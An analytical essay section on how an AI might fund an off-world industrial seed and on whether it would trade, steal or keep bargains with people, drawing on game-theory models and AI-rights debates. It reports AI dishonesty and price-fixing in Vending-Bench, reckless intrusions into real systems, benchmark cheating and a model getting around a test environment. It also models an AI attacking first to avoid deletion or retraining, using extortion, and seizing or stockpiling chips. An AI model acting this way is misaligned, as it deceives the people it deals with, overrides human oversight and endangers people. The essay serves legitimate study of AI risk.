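A state that denies AI legal personhood can still recognise a company that software manages. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* lists Utah and Tennessee among the states that let companies govern themselves by smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. A smart contract is much simpler than an AI, but the principle is close to Bayern's. Oklahoma's House has passed a bill against AI personhood that, according to BillTrack50, would not change the legal status of existing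 companies.

A bill in the Ohio Legislature, *H.B. 469*, would close more of this gap. An AI could not own property or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and its assets would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the sponsor wants to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. But the bill would be hard to apply to a human director who signed whatever an AI gave her.

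People who worry about AI gaining power disagree about these laws. Hoel and Aguirre, in *The Rights Monster* (2026), argue that granting personhood to advanced AI would be disastrous, and they recommend keeping natural persons in control. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* considers the state laws premature. It notes that personhood might encourage AI systems to behave safely but might also let them legally accumulate resources and power, and it takes no firm position on which effect would be larger.

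### Selling goods and services

An AI can sell software, designs or physical goods through a person or company that receives the payment. Customers and suppliers have to agree to the trade, and usually a bank or payment company does too. Whoever controls the account also has to be willing to spend the money as the AI wants, and an AI without its own company is most likely to fail at this step.

How much an AI could charge depends on competition. Tom Davidson of Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build robots. If only one company sold such systems, it could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains, but if several competed, most of the gains might go to the German factories.

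An AI would also have to be good at business. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic describes how its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who talked it into them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

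In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly ran the shop at a profit. They still had a weak grasp of the law. The AI shopkeeper was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until someone pointed out that the United States has banned onion futures since 1958. It also offered a security job at less than California's minimum wage.

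Andon Labs tests the same skills in a simulation called Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025. An AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, finding suppliers by email and paying a daily fee. In the second version of the test, the score is the bank balance after a simulated year. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate, paying for the seed's launch would take a year's profit from about 80,000 vending machines.

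Claude Opus 4.6 made some of this money dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it misled suppliers about its other orders to get lower prices. In a version of the simulation where several AIs compete, it organised its rivals into a price-fixing agreement, which would be a crime in a real American market. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Andon Labs saw signs that it knew it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved better with real customers. Still, an owner who told an AI to raise money for a rocket by any means would be giving it much the same instruction.

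In April 2026 an AI called Luna took over Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Quinn reports that Luna decides what to stock, sets prices and hires human employees. So an AI can already direct people who do physical work for it, though it needs a company to employ them.

### Earning wages

AI already does work that people used to do for a salary, but the employer pays the developer, usually through a subscription or by the amount of computing used. For an AI to earn a wage, the employer would have to pay it directly, the developer would have to give up its claim to the money, and the law would have to let the AI keep it. Salib and Goldstein want to change the law in this direction, for strategic reasons that bear on whether an AI would rather trade than steal. Without such a change, the closest substitute is a company that sells the AI's labour, which the law treats as an ordinary sale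 of services.

Wages are a poor way for an AI to build wealth because it can be copied. A skilled engineer earns a high salary partly because training another one takes years. But a developer can start another copy of an AI in minutes, so if copies compete freely for work, their pay should fall towards the cost of running them. Suppose 10,000 copies work 24 hours a day, and each earns $10 an hour more than it costs to run. They would make a combined profit of $876 million a year and could pay for the seed's launch after about eight months. If competition reduced the margin to 10 cents an hour, earning enough for the launch would take 68 years.

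Limiting the number of copies of an AI could keep its wages high. But the developer would usually be the one to set that limit, and would have little reason to let the AI have the extra income.

### Investing

An AI could invest money it had earned through a company, or manage a client's money for a fee. A broker or exchange would have to accept the account. Even Argentina's non-human corporations would need a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. Software can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, but a rocket company that accepted it would probably want to know who was buying.

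Investing is also a slow way to build a large sum from a small one. At an annual return r, a starting sum S reaches a target T in ln(T/S) ÷ ln(1 + r) years. At 10% a year, $1 million takes 67 years to reach $600 million. At 50% a year, which hardly any human investor has sustained for long, it takes about 16. An AI earning such returns would attract imitators, and its own trades would begin to move prices against it.

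The research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in October and November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model made a small profit. The other four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than half its stake. Luck could easily explain the ranking, because each model had only one account and the contest lasted less than three weeks. The models are also now more than a year old.

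An AI could instead ask investors to fund the seed. It would then need far less money of its own, but the investors would expect to own the factory, or at least to have a say in where it went.

### A company that outgrows the world

Investment could grow much faster if the AI bought machines that built more machines. In Davidson's scenario for Forethought, a company outgrows the rest of the world this way without leaving Earth. The company first gets a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research and then buying most of the world's AI chips, which it can use better than anyone else. It would then control nearly all the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, but would still need factories, robots and other physical capital.

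Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year couldn't buy more of this capital than the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, so it would have to multiply its own. After nine monthly doublings, the first $1 trillion becomes

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The nine months represent the time before a rival catches up in AI. Everything therefore depends on how quickly the capital can double:

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
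|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson himself estimates a doubling time of about one year for the period just after AI reaches human level. At that pace, when the company's monopoly ended, it would have capital worth less than half a per cent of the rest of the world's. This is one of his main reasons for thinking the scenario unlikely. Another is that governments might intervene, since the company could use its factories to make weapons.

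The example also assumes that everyone else's capital doesn't grow. If their capital doubled every year, the company would need about 9.4 months of monthly doubling to overtake them, slightly longer than its monopoly lasts. A somewhat larger starting stake would make up the difference.

He thinks the scenario is still plausible because very capable AI might speed up technology enough to make monthly doubling possible. He later edited the essay to say that he should have considered more advanced AI, after a burst of rapid improvement in AI software, and that this made the company more likely to succeed. A company could also refuse any trade that helped its rivals catch up.

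The early steps can be legal. The company can outbid others for chips, lobby for favourable rules and fight antitrust cases in court. Davidson also mentions sabotaging rivals with cyberattacks, which would be a crime, but his calculations don't depend on it.

An AI that wanted resources in space could stop much sooner. A company with $1 trillion, Davidson's starting point, could pay for the seed's launch with 0.06% of its capital. Getting its directors and its government to agree to the launch would be harder.

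### Do current models keep to the rules?

A lawful route is useful only if the AI keeps to it, and the record so far is mixed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

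The security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Even the lowest rate could matter for an AI raising money for a space programme, because it would have to complete many tasks. If the AI had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1% per task, that chance would be 98%. Ordinary business may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, and a single lapse might be as minor as a false entry in a report. But the Vending-Bench cartel shows that breaking the rules can also be profitable, so a company whose AI is willing to break them may have a better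 chance of affording a rocket.

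## Would an AI trade if it could steal?

An AI that misleads a supplier over an invoice usually still needs that supplier next month. Seizing a launch site or a chip factory would be much more serious, because it would turn the people who run it into enemies. The AI needs these people until it reaches the independence point, so until then it has to weigh what it could take at once against what it could earn by trading with them for years.

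In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this choice as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". They focus on AIs of moderate power. People can't reliably control such an AI, but it could lose a fight and still has something to gain from people. People could switch off a weaker AI, and a much stronger one could take what it wanted at little risk.

### Why each side would attack under present law

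Today an AI is its developer's property, so the developer may retrain or delete it. The developer will usually want to if the AI's goals differ even moderately from the developer's own, since an AI that shares 40% of the developer's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. But deletion would stop the AI from achieving anything, which gives it a reason to act against the developer first. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the developer's side, so it has a reason to disable them too.

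In the model, each player either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, that includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for the AI whatever humans do. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which assumes that a winner gains the loser's resources, that striking first is better than having to defend, and that a war between two attackers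 destroys the most.

An AI that needs people to build its rockets would gain less by defeating them, so a one-sided attack might bring it 2,000 instead of 5,000. It would then prefer peace if it could count on humans to leave it alone. But humans would still do better by attacking, and an AI that expected this would attack too, because it would get 1,000 by fighting and nothing otherwise. With these payoffs, an AI's need for people doesn't prevent a conflict as long as people have reason to delete it.

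Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only under some payoffs. The AI would obey humans if obeying brought it more than 1,000, and humans would accept the arrangement if it left them more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, humans could give the AI 1,500 and keep 3,500. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work, since the two shares have to add up to more than 4,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans give something up by granting the right. They might withdraw it later, or attack early if they expected the AI to grow stronger.

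### How contracts change the game

Contracts let both sides gain from trade. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6 and pays 3 for them. She gains 3 and the seller receives 3. Without courts, each would be tempted to take what the other offered and give nothing in return. If each can sue the other for damages, both do better by keeping the bargain.

An agreement not to fight would be unenforceable, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts along with the loser. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary deals. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, then do another job for more. It would need the right to own property to keep its earnings. It would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, since otherwise a customer could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

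If each deal brings each side 3, then 1,667 deals bring 5,001, slightly more than a one-sided attack would. Each side then does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but it still does better to attack if it expects an attack. The two sides therefore need a way to reassure each other. One option is to grant the rights while AIs are still weak. Humans would give up real profits by doing so, which would make their commitment easier to believe.

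The sum of 5,001 overstates the case for trade in two ways. It gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if the attacker lost everything it had already earned from trade. An AI that could keep those earnings would compare the 5,000 only with the gains from trade still to come.

The argument also fails if both sides know which deal will be the last, because neither would then have future trade to lose. The launch phase will end, though the two sides may not know when.

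There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people studied had similar needs and lifespans and lived under governments that could punish violence, so the results may not carry over to an AI.

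### When is trade worth more than seizure?

A simple test looks only at the future. Trade is better for the AI when

v / (1 − d) > pS

Here v is what the AI gains from trade in each period, S is what it would gain from a successful seizure, and p is the chance that a seizure succeeds. A failed seizure brings nothing. The discount factor d is the weight the AI gives to a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now, and it also reflects the chance that the trade will continue. The left side is the sum of the discounted gains from trade, v + dv + d²v and so on.

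Suppose an AI gains $1 billion a year from trade and has a discount factor of 0.95, so its future trade is worth $20 billion. A launch company's rockets, factories and launch site would be worth $100 billion to it. If it has a 10% chance of seizing them, the attempt is worth $10 billion, and the AI does better to trade. Seizure becomes the better choice if its chance rises to 50%, because the attempt is then worth $50 billion.

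| Chance of success | Value of the attempt | Yearly trade needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 billion | $250 million |
| 10% | $10 billion | $500 million |
| 20% | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 90% | $90 billion | $4.5 billion |

As the AI grows stronger, p rises. Trade stays ahead only if v rises in proportion, or if something else makes seizure less attractive.

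Dependence on people can make trade the better choice for an AI by lowering S. A captured launch site needs engineers, propellant and spare parts. If the staff and suppliers refused to work for the AI, the site might be worth only $10 billion to it. Trade would then be worth more to the AI than seizing the site, even if the seizure were certain to succeed. People could therefore be safe for a time from an AI that would defeat them in a fight. They would lose this protection as robots learned to do their jobs, or if the AI could force them to work or deceive them about who was in charge.

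The other two variables depend partly on law and business practice. An AI that can't legally keep its earnings has a v of zero, unless it cares about its owner's profits or someone lets it spend the money. If v is zero, any chance of a successful seizure looks better than trade. Developers also routinely replace old models, which lowers the discount factor, d. If an AI has a 50% chance of being replaced each year, d can't be higher than 0.5. Trade that brings in $1 billion a year is then worth at most $2 billion in total, while a 5% chance of seizing $100 billion is worth $5 billion.

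With the numbers from the contract game (a gain of 3 per deal and a certain 5,000 from attack), trade is worth more than attack only if d is above 0.9994. An AI that made a deal every day could meet this condition fairly easily, because it would have to value next year's gains at about 80% of this year's. An AI that made one deal a year would have to value a gain a thousand years away at more than half its present worth. Frequent small contracts are therefore much safer than a few large ones. A space programme that buys a few launches a year would be closer to the more dangerous yearly case, although it might also buy parts and power every day.

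### What would people have to sell?

During the launch phase, people can sell rockets, chips and energy because they own them. Whether they could also keep selling their labour depends on comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour but charges $300. The lawyer hires him because she would lose $500 in fees by doing it herself.

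An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if robots could do the work better, because robots would use chips it needed for something more valuable and people wouldn't. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would have no reason to employ workers who used more of it than its own machines, and might do better to take the power supply for itself.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. If developers can keep adding machines that do a job for less than a person needs for food and shelter, people may find work only at wages they can't live on.

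### Could rights make an AI too strong?

An AI with property could spend its income on research to improve itself, on weapons or on political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if an AI of moderate power used them to become so strong that it neither feared a fight nor needed trade. They answer that conflict with such an AI is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

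However, delaying a conflict could leave people much worse off. Suppose they have a 50% chance of winning an early conflict and no chance of winning a later one. Rights then improve their odds only if they prevent the later conflict more than half the time. If there is also a 50% chance that people could keep control without any conflict, their odds without rights rise to 75%, so rights would have to prevent the later conflict more than 75% of the time. The case for rights is therefore strongest for people who doubt that control will work.

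Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it would have to report how it used its computing power. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone. To deter AIs further, people could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Losing that production would hurt an AI that needed chips from Earth far more than it would hurt most people.

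None of these duties refers to space, but a seed could weaken all of them. A successful seed could eventually supply an AI with chips and power, while an AI that bought a weapon would still need to get both from Earth.

### Might AIs respect property for their own sake?

Salib and Goldstein's reason for peace no longer holds once people have nothing to sell. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs might still respect human property, because taking it would put their own property at risk.

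Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could win a war, and they could change the constitution to make the seizure legal. Each American outside Alaska would get roughly $3,000. He thinks the states hold back mainly because everyone would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

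His main evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the collapse came from the loss of property rights.

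Assadi expects a future economy to contain many AIs of different abilities. If the strongest took everything from people because people were useless, weaker AIs could expect the same treatment when newer models overtook them. They might then demand higher pay or refuse to work. Even an AI sure of its own position could lose money if its suppliers no longer felt secure.

Filan objected that AIs could distinguish owners who still do useful work from those who don't, so robbing people wouldn't threaten any working AI. Assadi answered that any AI may become obsolete and would want to keep its savings. That answer holds only if AI keeps improving and old models can't upgrade. Filan also noted that conquest might tempt AIs more than it tempts people, because the winners could run copies of themselves on the losers' computers. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the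 losers could leave little worth taking.

Assadi also argues that letting AIs demand wages would give companies a commercial reason to align AIs with the companies' interests. A company could then recover its training costs only by building AIs that chose to hand over some of their earnings. Filan doubted that property rights would add much, since a company that could build such an AI could presumably get it to do other things too. Assadi agreed that the rights would be much less useful if alignment were sure to last, but he expects the values of later AIs to drift. He thinks that where alignment is hard, letting AIs demand wages would discourage companies from building them at all. He works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in how governments treat AI.

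Even if Assadi is right, his argument applies only to what people already own. It gives an AI a reason to pay for the launch site, but not to leave unowned asteroids alone.

### When would respect for property break down?

Assadi says his argument fails if a single AI becomes stronger than everyone else, because it would not need anyone's trust. This could happen if AI software improved itself very quickly. Researchers describe the pace with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1. But he puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement at only 5–10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed and new data would be scarce. He relied partly on weaknesses that models had when he last edited the essay in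 January 2026, such as trouble booking flights, so this part of his case weakens as models improve.

The argument also fails if AIs become so good at coordinating that they don't need property rules to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that they will. Rational parties can still fail to agree because each hides its strength or can't commit to keeping the deal later. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide a back door in it. A moderate advantage in coordination may not matter much, just as Amazon doesn't take a beach ice cream seller's stock even though it is far better organised.

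AIs could also exclude humans as a class. A rule that only AIs may own property would be easy for every AI to understand and would threaten none of them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why such a clear boundary is dangerous. Law usually protects the weak because would-be robbers expect the majority to punish them, and because one robbery makes the next more likely, which gives others a reason to oppose it. If the dividing line is obvious, a would-be robber can expect its own side to join in, and the robbery can look like a special case that nobody will repeat.

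It recommends having many kinds of robots and human–robot combinations, all under the same laws. Assadi similarly warns that denying AIs rights would give them a common cause, citing massacres during slave revolts. If this is correct, Tennessee's decision to exclude every machine from its definition of "person" could make human property less safe in the long run, even if it stops AIs from building up wealth now.

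Assadi's historical cases are mixed. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, he notes, and neither the Mongols nor the Conquistadors took everything from the peoples they conquered. He thinks the removal of the Cherokee under President Andrew Jackson harmed even the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers and the wars against them became worse. But the settlers kept the land, even though the Cherokee had treaties, farms and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour. The later harm fell largely on other people, so it did little to deter those who gained from the removal.

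Assadi thinks Tasmania is the most plausible case of a total seizure that served the interests of those who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. By his account, its people gradually lost much of their technology and had no authorities with whom the colonists could negotiate. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi wrongly writes that they died out; Aboriginal Tasmanians live on the island today. But the colonists did take the land, and their own property remained secure because the line between them and their victims was clear to everyone. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful, separate society of AIs suddenly confronted them, and safer if AIs and people had long worked in the same organisations.

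### Freedom, law and values

Matthew Barnett expects AIs with their own goals to appear before any AI could take over the world. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that strict control would encourage them to hide those goals for fear of deletion or retraining. An AI that wanted paperclips could openly buy them if it had the right to own property and make contracts. He would still keep some controls. He thinks people would lose little by granting these rights if AIs turned out to be friendly, since the AIs could donate their income to people.

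A critic in the discussion under the essay replied that an AI that could own property might still want to evade taxes or start a pandemic, and would look for ways to do so in secret. He imagines one that could double its wealth if some of its human partners died, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it had before. Barnett answered that good institutions make most such plans fail, and that in the near term an AI would face a strong human reaction. The critic thinks institutions work partly because nearly all people want to fit in with those around them, so a society of ruthless AIs would need much stricter safeguards.

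They also disagreed about bargaining. Barnett cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rational parties go to war when they fail to find a deal that both would prefer to fighting. The critic pointed out that such a deal can be extortion. An AI that controlled a power grid could offer to leave it running in return for rockets, and people might agree because a blackout would be worse. The AI could then make the same threat again. Barnett accepted that this could happen but thought people would still be better off than if AI had never existed.

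The economist Robin Hanson also puts law first. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), he compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree wants low prices and protection from theft, and doesn't much care what the locals value. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their investments if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted above all to please people would be far better for them than one that only traded.

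Hanson's comparison also assumes that the country stays law-abiding. A commenter on his essay wrote that the law would have to stop anyone from gathering all the power, which is hard if AIs become much stronger than the governments that enforce it.

### Could an AI limit its own power?

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, describes conditions under which an AI would choose to remain weak. He starts from a "jungle economy", where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People have strengths from 0 to 1. An AI that wants to make paperclips starts at 0 and can spend resources to reach a strength y. If people of strength s hold f(s), and reaching y costs c(y), the AI chooses the y that maximises

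∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

Suppose people hold a total of 10 units, spread evenly across the strengths, and c(y) = 4y². Each increase in strength brings in more than it uses, so the AI goes all the way to 1, using 4 units to take 10. If strength takes more resources to build, with c(y) = 10y², the AI stops at 0.5 because any further increase would use more than it brought in.

Gans then assumes that the AI can gain such power only by creating a separate AI specialised in accumulating it. The new AI would become stronger than its creator and could take its creator's resources too. The paperclip AI therefore has the same reason to leave the new AI switched off that people have to leave a paperclip AI switched off. It would create AIs that do research, because they have no means of taking anything, and would get its resources through trade.

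A seed could pose the same problem for an AI. A seed on a distant asteroid would have to make most of its own decisions, and once its industry grew, it might become stronger than the AI that sent it. The AI in Gans's argument might therefore prefer the Moon, where it could direct the machines from Earth, or might not launch a seed at all.

Gans acknowledges that his result depends on the new AI being a separate agent. If an AI can improve itself and keep its original goals, it faces no threat from a successor, and the first calculation applies again. An AI might also send a faithful copy of itself with the seed. Even if every paperclip AI restrained itself, a person could still build an AI to accumulate power.

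### Would AIs end up owning nearly everything?

AIs that always traded honestly could still become much richer than people. Suppose AIs begin with a thousandth of the world's wealth and increase it by 30% a year, while human wealth grows by 5%. AIs would own half of everything after about 32 years and 99% after about 54. By then, people would be about 14 times as rich as they were at the start. Barnett would accept something like this, since he thinks a comfortable retirement would make creating such AIs worthwhile for him.

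Gans goes further and writes that people can't be worse off if an AI gets everything through voluntary trade. But trade between other parties can change the prices people pay and the wages they earn. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recalls that most horses could no longer earn their keep. He also points out that richer buyers can outbid everyone else for goods in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view. Heavy rockets would be one of those goods in the launch phase. If SpaceX could fly only a few hundred Starships a year, AIs with 99% of the world's wealth could legally buy every flight.

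People could keep a larger share by owning part of what AIs earn. In the AXRP interview, Assadi suggests that a developer might hold some, but not all, of the equity in each AI it creates. If people held a permanent 10% claim on the income of every AI, including any that other AIs created, their share of total income would never fall below 10%. Governments would have to enforce that claim against AIs that had far more money than human citizens, and Barnett's critic expects rich AIs to lobby for lower taxes and weaker rules, as companies do now.

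## Would it keep its bargains once it no longer needed Earth?

Suppose an AI promises, in return for rockets and chips, never to harm people or take the sunlight that falls on Earth. While it still needs chips, people can respond to a breach by stopping deliveries. After the independence point that threat no longer works, and both sides can foresee this. Game theorists call this an end-of-game problem, and it can ruin cooperation long before the end.

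### How a known ending undoes cooperation

Imagine that an AI and its suppliers make one deal a year for three years, after which the AI is independent. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs for a sale that no court enforces:

| | Suppliers keep the deal | Suppliers cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps the deal** | 3 each | AI 0, suppliers 5 |
| **AI cheats** | AI 5, suppliers 0 | 1 each |

In the third year, neither side has any future trade to protect. If the suppliers deliver, the AI gets 5 by cheating and 3 by paying. If they cheat, it gets 1 by cheating and nothing by paying. The suppliers face the same choice, so both sides cheat. In the second year, both expect cheating in the third whatever they do now, so they have nothing to gain from honesty and cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to the first year. Each side ends up with 3 in total, instead of the 9 it would have got from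 three honest years.

Reasoning backward from the end like this is called backward induction. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) includes a proof for a similar game with any fixed and known number of rounds, so cooperation would break down over thirty years of deals just as it would over three.

Courts can enforce the early deals, because an AI that still buys from Earth has assets there that a judge could seize. But no judge could collect damages from an independent factory on an asteroid, so the last shipment the AI needs from Earth is the most dangerous. If people expect the AI to break its promises after that, they have a reason to withhold the chips that would complete its independence. An AI that expects this has a reason to seize the chips or stockpile them in secret.

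A related danger is that the stronger side may attack before a rising rival overtakes it. Political scientists call this the Thucydides trap. Salib and Goldstein think profitable trade can avoid the trap, though in their model, this works only if the trade has no fixed end.

Real players don't always follow this logic. In experiments with people, 10–20% typically still cooperate in the final round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models in games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all.

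The Claude models may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or they may not have applied backward induction, and Affonso can't tell which. All the models tested are older than today's leading ones, and they were playing for points. Still, the Gemini result shows that a model can behave well while bad behaviour has consequences and stop when it no longer does.

### When nobody knows the date

Cooperation is easier to sustain if neither side knows which deal will be the last. Suppose there is a constant chance δ that the AI will still need Earth next year, and each side deals honestly until the other cheats, then cheats forever. With the payoffs above, honesty is worth 3/(1 − δ) to the AI. Cheating now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), because it brings 5 once and 1 a year afterwards. Honesty is at least as good when

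δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Cooperation can last if the AI has a 10% chance of becoming independent each year, which makes δ 0.9, but not if the chance is 60%. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies the same formula to a game between people and an AI. With that game's payoffs, cooperation can last only if the chance of another round is at least 35%, and the players had an 80% chance. But mutual cheating is also stable in such games, so uncertainty about when the game will end makes cooperation possible without ensuring it.

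Language models cooperate more steadily when they don't know when a game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that didn't know the game's length cooperated about 89–95% of the time through the fifteenth round.

The launch phase is less favourable than these games because the chance of independence rises as the industry learns to make more of its own parts. If both sides can name a year by which the AI will certainly be independent, backward induction can start from that year. An AI that runs the factory and counts the spare chips could also recognise the last delivery it needs while its suppliers still expect many more.

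Other AIs can change the result if the AI's reputation affects its future dealings with them. According to *CoopEval* (2026), this requires that players can see how others behaved before and that they expect to play again, perhaps with new partners. Suppose cheating people gains the AI 2 units once, but makes other AIs trust it less, so that it loses 2 units of trade a year starting the next year. If it values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, the lost trade is worth 18 units, and it does better to keep its word.

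But the other AIs would have to care that it had cheated people. They might care for fear of being cheated next, as Assadi expects, but not if they saw people as a separate class.

### Would it leave Earth its sunlight?

Sunlight is a good test of such a promise because Earth needs so little of it. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. Some supporters of rapid AI development conclude that people would be safe, because the solar system is so large that an AI would have no use for Earth.

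Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), a writer on AI risk, rejects this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, but Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, and he could easily spend the money on something he wanted instead. Similarly, an AI would lose little by leaving the gap, but it would still need a reason to do so.

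Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage might let people keep selling their labour, but that doesn't mean they would make better use of Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence would.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that at least one AI will want as much energy as it can get. He expects this because companies profit from AIs that persist with hard problems. In a security test in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found another way into the test system, started the program itself and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it. These points are better evidence that AIs will be persistent than that they will want unlimited energy, since an AI could work very hard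 to cure a disease and then stop.

Nate Soares (2023), who works with Yudkowsky, points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could kill everyone without attacking anyone, since Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun with energy collectors. Earth might not get as cold as he suggests, because the collectors would have to give off the energy they used as infrared light. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth could stay fairly warm, but plants can't grow on infrared light, so people would still starve. A rule against crossing people's boundaries might not forbid enclosing the Sun.

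The swarm would threaten Earth's sunlight only long after the AI had stopped needing Earth. At the pace in Stone's example, the swarm would collect a thousandth of the Sun's light after 33 years, and people would barely notice the dimming. After ten more doublings, which would take a little over six years, it would collect all of it. An AI that had promised to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight might have to keep that promise for decades after people had lost the power to enforce it.

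### Why it might leave a gap

In the discussion under Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI would spare people if it cared about them even very slightly. He guesses that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks an AI's preferences are likely to be messy enough to include a small concern for the civilisation that made it.

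This assumes the concern would lead the AI to keep actual people alive. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also warns that it might preserve an altered version of humanity, just as people who protected nature might redesign it to remove animal suffering. And an AI that slightly disliked people could act on that dislike with just as few resources.

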